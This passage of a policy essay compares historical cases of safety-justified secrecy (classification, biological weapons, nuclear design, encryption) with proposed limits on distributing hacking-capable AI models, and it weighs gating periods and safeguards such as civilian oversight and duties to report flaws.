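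The reasons for needless secrecy were often trivial. One intelligence agency classified a memo about a family day because the person who signed it was under cover. When the commission's staff asked why certain slides were secret, one answer was, "This is just the way we prepare our materials." The National Security Archive's *Secrecy vs. Disclosure* (2013) describes a 1976 CIA study that found some offices gave reports the highest classification to make them look more important. One office routinely added codeword material so it could use a faster printing press.

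Blanton described a highly experienced reviewer who blacked out the middle of a White House email and, a little over a week later, blacked out the top and bottom of another copy instead. Because redactions can be this inconsistent, the passages that the NSA removed from the FBI's 1993 briefing on encryption may contain an intelligence motive for key escrow, or nothing of much interest.

Some classification was deliberate rather than habitual. The Moynihan Commission concluded that officials too often used classification "to deny the public an understanding of the policymaking process". It also accepted that some secrecy was vital, for example to protect informants' lives.

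The count of fifteen cases could change as more old records are declassified. In 1997 the government held more than 1.5 billion pages of classified records over 25 years old. *The Perils of Keeping Secrets*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a later book by Moynihan, objected that he had understated the progress, since agencies had declassified about 400 million pages in two years. Even at that rate, clearing the archives would take years.

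### Biological weapons

A government can also give up a dangerous technology itself. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons and limit its research to defence. He presented the decisions as "major initiatives in the disarmament field" (Nixon 1969, *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*). No treaty yet required the United States to give up its stocks, which included more than 200 pounds of anthrax. The convention banning such weapons followed in 1972.

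Nixon warned that biological weapons could cause global epidemics. The declassified papers in Wampler (2001), *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, show that the administration also had political reasons for giving them up. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had asked for a review because he expected growing criticism of the programmes. The day after the announcement, Nixon had Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, tell White House staff that President Johnson could not have achieved as much. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had also given Kissinger studies arguing that the weapons were very risky and of limited use. The danger was real, but the decision was easier because some of the government's advisers did not value the weapons highly.

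The renunciation was also incomplete. Nixon's order allowed work on offensive uses where developing defences required it. Nixon may have renounced the weapons in good faith, but in 1975 a Senate investigation revealed that the CIA had secretly kept a small stock of biological agents, including 100 grams of anthrax, in violation of the ban.

The Soviet Union went much further by keeping a secret biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 convention. In 1979 anthrax escaped from the programme at Sverdlovsk, in the deadliest accident of its kind during the Cold War. The public reason for the ban was sound, but the Soviet government had secretly exempted itself. Wampler reports that the Soviets in turn suspected that the United States had never given up its own programme, partly because defensive research left room for offensive work.

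### Nuclear weapon design

Secrecy about nuclear weapons guarded against a real danger and also preserved an American lead. It began in April 1940, more than two years before the Manhattan Project, when American scientists agreed among themselves not to publish work that might help Germany build a bomb. The United States had no nuclear weapons at the time, so the scientists had no lead in weapons to protect.

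Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist G. N. Flyorov noticed that Enrico Fermi and other leading scientists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded from their silence that the Americans were working in secret, and he urged Stalin to start building a bomb.

After the war, the first draft of the Atomic Energy Act favoured the free exchange of basic science. After reports of Soviet spying appeared, a Senate committee rewrote the bill. Under the 1946 Act, information about making atomic weapons was secret from the moment anyone produced it, unless officials released it. People later called such information "born classified". The committee wrote openly of defence and security, and also of the research needed to keep the country's place among other nations, "to say nothing of retaining our advantage". It admitted that other countries would discover the same facts of nature and that secrecy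 offered only temporary protection.

By 1954 the American nuclear monopoly was over. President Eisenhower told Congress that the old restrictions no longer suited the facts, and a new law let private companies see some of the secret data if they followed security rules. The change fits a mixed-motive control well, because officials relaxed the rules on civilian nuclear power, where secrecy was holding back industry, but kept them for weapon designs, where the danger to the public remained.

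### When a benefit points to a pretext

A safety reason is a pretext if officials would not have adopted the restriction, or not in that form, without the state's benefit. Knowing that the state benefited does little to establish this, as another invented example shows:

1. Out of 100 restrictions, 10 are pretexts and 90 are honest.
2. The state benefits from all 10 pretexts. It also benefits from 72 of the honest restrictions, because governments so often exempt themselves.
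3. Someone who learns only that the state benefited from a restriction is looking at one of these 82. The chance that it is a pretext has risen from 10 per cent to 12 per cent.
4. Suppose officials falsely denied the benefit in six of the pretexts and in seven of the honest cases, where they wanted to protect a real secret. A restriction with such a denial has a 46 per cent chance of being a pretext.

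Different starting numbers would give different results. But when honest restrictions also commonly benefit the state, such a benefit is always weak evidence that a restriction is dishonest. A false denial can be considerably stronger evidence.

The inference that a safety reason hid a state interest is also stronger when the agency that benefits from a rule helped write it, and when the rule serves that agency while undermining the rule's stated purpose. The 56-bit key and Dual_EC meet both conditions, and each weakness left the standard's users less safe.

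The same inference does not hold for restrictions on nuclear weapon design, because a country without nuclear weapons would still have good reason to stop bomb designs from spreading. The question does not arise for Selective Availability, because the military benefit was the stated reason.

Sometimes a second motive is likely for only part of a restriction, such as the worldwide reach of Britain's first order to Apple.

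The inference that a safety reason hid a state interest is weakest where secrecy would serve both equally well. The pause on AI code-breaking research is such a case for now, because officials who feared Chinese theft would want to keep the discoveries secret, and so would officials who hoped to use them.

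## What the record implies for limits on distributing AI

A restriction may protect the public even if it also serves a state's interest. Releasing AI models that can hack is dangerous because criminals can use them, but restricting them is also dangerous because it leaves them in the hands of a government and a few companies. People who have weighed these dangers since 2025 have reached three main positions.

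### Three positions

Critics think limits on distributing AI will concentrate power and won't last long enough to be worth it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call such limits "brittle" because they depend on a single barrier. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are well known and rival states can catch up within months. A government determined to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to keep adding controls. It would need to license new models and restrict open-weight ones, and it might try to control where AI researchers can move. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather pay for better defences at schools, hospitals and power companies. They ask anyone who favours restrictions to say where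 they would stop.

In a June 2026 statement that Willison (2026) reposted, the AI researcher and teacher Jeremy Howard objected to a company reserving its best model for itself. He proposed that a lab that wants to slow AI's self-improvement should stop using its own top model for AI research and let everyone else have it. He wrote that Anthropic was doing the opposite and so increasing a "dangerous power imbalance". His statement was about AI research, not hacking, but it raises the question of whether those who set a limit should also have to obey it.

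The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that the US government could use model reviews and export controls to discipline companies that displease it, and that other countries may turn to Chinese AI if Washington can cut off their access to American AI.

People who favor limits on distributing AI start from the premise that attackers have an advantage over defenders. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes keeping the most dangerous abilities from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. It argues that defenders may not always be able to catch up by spending more. Its example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, a costly American attempt to build a shield against nuclear missiles that never produced one that worked. The paper also wants states to compete in military AI,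 so its proposal would openly combine public safety with state advantage. But it rejects a single government project that seeks a monopoly, because rivals would probably sabotage or attack it.

A third group would keep some limits but bind governments too. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that a few officials or executives with sole access to very advanced AI could use it to seize power. If an ability is too dangerous to publish, Forethought would share it with auditors, AI safety institutes and both the executive and the legislature, and have several of them monitor its use. Hacking tools would go first to those who secure critical systems, including the military, so intelligence agencies would not necessarily get them later than hospitals. The paper is about AI far more capable than the models of 2025, but its remedy suits any tool that one agency might otherwise control alone.

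The three positions are closer on short limits than on permanent ones. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could help by "giving defenders more time to prepare", and the Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. They will find it harder to agree on what to do once an open-weight model has the same abilities. Defenders of limits then have to restrict open models or accept that the limit has ended, while critics have to explain how to protect a water plant that cannot patch its software.

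### How far the historical comparison holds

The failure of the encryption limits, which critics often cite, is an imperfect precedent for AI because encryption mainly protects the people who use it. Limiting key length made honest users easier to rob or spy on. A hacking model, by contrast, finds flaws that its user can either fix or exploit, so withholding it hinders both criminals and people who would use it to repair software.

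*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to compare these effects. In its model, an AI company decides how long defenders should have a new system before attackers get it. The two sides then race over the same flaws. An attacker only has to find a flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. A defender has to find the flaw, write a fix, test it, release it and wait for users to install it.

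When attackers and defenders received each new generation of AI at the same time, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks became about a quarter more frequent and defenders were hardly better off. When defenders received Mythos Preview about 168 days early, attacks were about a fifth less frequent than they were with an immediate public release. The direction of this result is more reliable than the number of days. The researchers estimated each side's speed by asking five experts simulated with GPT-5.1, and they chose a penalty for delay at which the best head start was neither zero nor unlimited.

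There is also evidence that defenders can gain from tools everyone has. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated programs have found flaws faster than people for years, and that these programs, which anyone could download, became core defensive tools. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws it found with Mythos Preview. "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively," it wrote in *The zero-days are numbered*. But Mozilla had early access, and browsers are among the easiest programs to update.

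Officials could not recall encryption software such as DES once someone abroad had downloaded it, but the developer of a gated model can log requests, ban users and withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Limits on AI can therefore work better than the encryption limits did, at least for a while.

The same control gives the state more leverage. A foreign bank could use strong encryption without Washington's permission once it had downloaded the software, but a bank that relies on a gated model can lose access overnight. GPS is a better precedent than encryption here, since the Pentagon could degrade everyone's signal until civilians learned to correct the error. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a newsletter published soon after the June shutdown, reported that businesses and states were hurrying to find AI "that no one else can terminate". The state may also be tempted to exploit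 logs, since a record of the flaws that foreign companies are looking for would be valuable to an intelligence agency.

Open-weight models are the equivalent way around a limit on AI. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best one in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was as good at hacking as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The two organisations used different tests, so the later figure does not show that the gap has widened.

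Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, so open models may take longer to match it. AISI cautioned that its own estimate could not predict how soon open models would make a similar jump. Still, a limit on closed models would probably delay wide access to similar capabilities by months rather than years. If a limit on AI outlasted its purpose by more than a year, as the 40-bit export limit did, then for most of the time it was in force it would restrict something anyone could download.

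The comparison holds well in one respect. The NSA can now gain from unfixed flaws in foreign systems, just as it gained from foreign messages that stayed readable.

### A six-month gate: an invented example

Suppose a new AI model can find 100 serious flaws in widely used software. Its developer gates it for six months, after which anyone can use it or an open-weight model just as good. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that:

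- anyone with the model finds all 100 flaws at once
- defenders need three months to write, test and install the fixes
- criminals cannot find the flaws until the gate ends
- an intelligence agency has the model from the first day and keeps what it finds secret.

The result depends on when defenders get the model:

| When defenders get the model | Fixes installed | Time criminals can use the flaws | Time the agency can use the flaws |
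|---|---|---|---|
| First day, with no gate | After 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| First day of the gate | After 3 months | None | 3 months |
| After 1 month | After 4 months | None | 4 months |
| After 4 months | After 7 months | 1 month | 7 months |
| After 6 months, when the gate ends | After 9 months | 3 months | 9 months |

If defenders have the model from the first day, the gate spares the public three months of criminal attacks. The agency can use the flaws for the same three months as it could without a gate, but without criminals using them too. If defenders have to wait until the gate ends, criminals still get their three months, only later, and the agency gets nine months instead of three.

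Each month that defenders wait extends the agency's head start by a month. The first three months of waiting cause no criminal attacks, because the fixes still arrive before the gate ends, but each later month adds a month of attacks. Officials could therefore give an agency a short head start, such as the 30 days in the June order, and sincerely believe that it was harmless.

Giving access to fewer defenders also leaves the agency more flaws to use. Suppose the approved partners maintain software that contains 60 of the flaws, while the other 40 are in products whose makers have no access. The last row of the table applies to those 40, even if the partners started on the first day.

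Giving defenders access before the agency gets it has the opposite effect. A two-month lead would leave the agency one month to use the flaws, and a three-month lead would leave it none, except against targets that had not installed the fixes.

Three months is a reasonable guess for how long the fixes would take, but many organisations would need longer. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) cites a median of 43 days for companies to then install patches for critical flaws in 2025, up from 32 the year before. Together these make about two months, but half of companies took longer than the median to install patches.

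The example also understates what criminals can do during the gate. Once a fix is published, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw and work out how to exploit it. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had done the same with Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, for about $1,000 each. If a fix becomes public after one month and the slowest users take two more months to install it, criminals could have up to two months to attack them, even though the model is still gated.

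### Seven safeguards

Serving defenders first would change the figures in the table most. It would address both the late warning to Microsoft about the flaw behind EternalBlue and the weeks in 2026 when the NSA had Mythos Preview and CISA did not. But access helps defenders little if they cannot keep up with the repairs. By 22 May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws in open-source software that Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked the company to slow down. Anthropic said that many of the reports were recent and that it had probably missed some patches. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the data "fishy" and criticised the company for not releasing the details.

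*Asymmetry by Design* suggests that a trusted operator could keep such a model, run simulated attacks on other organisations and tell them what to fix. This would help defenders, such as hospitals, that lack the staff to use the model themselves. However, the report names government as a possible operator, and an intelligence agency in that role would acquire a list of those organisations' weaknesses. The plan would be safer with a civilian operator that had a duty to report every flaw it found.

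An expiry date would prevent a limit from continuing by default, as the secrecy order on the F-111's radar-absorbing tiles did. Companies can already set such dates. In August 2026 Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested its safeguards and gave selected security partners access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But a date chosen in advance may arrive before power companies and hospitals are ready, and nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. Officials may also renew a limit automatically, as they can with invention secrecy orders. A better rule would end the limit after six months unless officials produced new evidence that it still kept something from attackers, which would be hard once an open model had the same abilities.

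Public criteria set by law would remedy the secrecy of the August testing framework, which left smaller companies unsure which models it covered. They would also meet Kapoor and Narayanan's demand that supporters of limits say where they would stop. Legislative debate can also narrow a rule. Kapoor and Narayanan recall a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Its first draft would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions on the internet, but the version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime.

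AI changes faster than Congress legislates, and a badly drafted definition can restrict people who defend computer systems, as the 2015 draft rule on intrusion software would have done. Congress could reduce these problems by specifying in law which AI abilities justify a limit, who decides and how long the limit may last, while leaving the questions used to test for those abilities secret and easy to update.

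Court review would limit the kind of discretion that officials had over munitions licences and invention secrecy orders. Bernstein's lawsuit over encryption code shows what review can achieve, but it took about four years to reach an appeals court ruling, eight times as long as the gate in the example. Judges may also defer to secret evidence that they feel unqualified to question. The law could address the delay by letting officials impose a limit for 30 days, then requiring them to persuade a judge to extend it. Giving the judge independent technical advice would be harder, because most experts with the necessary clearance work for the government or its contractors.

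Putting a civilian body in charge would remove the conflict of interest that the NSA had over the 56-bit key and Dual_EC, and has again under the June order. AISI, a civilian institute, has tested leading models on simulated company networks and published the results, which weakens the usual objection that only the NSA knows enough about hacking. However, British intelligence reportedly got Mythos Preview through AISI.

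A better objection is that civilian agencies issued both weakened standards, and neither agency had the expertise or independence to resist the NSA. A civilian body would need its own specialists and computers. The NSA could give it written advice, which the public might read later, but should not have a veto.

Reports on government use would address a gap in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose published figures omit the number of flaws withheld. For gated models, a useful report would give the number of flaws agencies found, the number they disclosed to manufacturers and how long they waited to do so. Intelligence officials could fairly object that even totals may help an opponent judge an agency's capabilities. Forethought proposes publishing an edited version and giving the full one to legislators from all major parties. This is a reasonable compromise, although legislators who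 learn of an abuse in secret may be unable to tell anyone.

Applying the same limits to governments would be the most far-reaching option. It would address the oldest pattern in the record, in which a government restricts others and exempts itself, sometimes in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. A strict version would prohibit agencies from attacking others with a model that the public was barred from using. The objection is that foreign intelligence services would not be bound. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that militaries want these abilities and that nobody can yet verify a promise to give them up. An American agency that complied would collect less intelligence while its rivals used their own models, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether it had complied.

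A duty to report flaws would be easier to defend than a ban. Suppose the agency in the example may use the model from the first day but must tell manufacturers about every flaw within three months. The 40 flaws that no partner is looking for would then be fixed after six months instead of nine. This would cut the time criminals have to use those flaws from three months to none, and the agency's time from nine months to six. A one-month deadline would cut the agency's time to four months. The agency would lose some sources early, and it could ask for exceptions for its most important targets. Those exceptions would need a strict limit and an outside check, or they could become a loophole like the existing review's exemption for purchased flaws.
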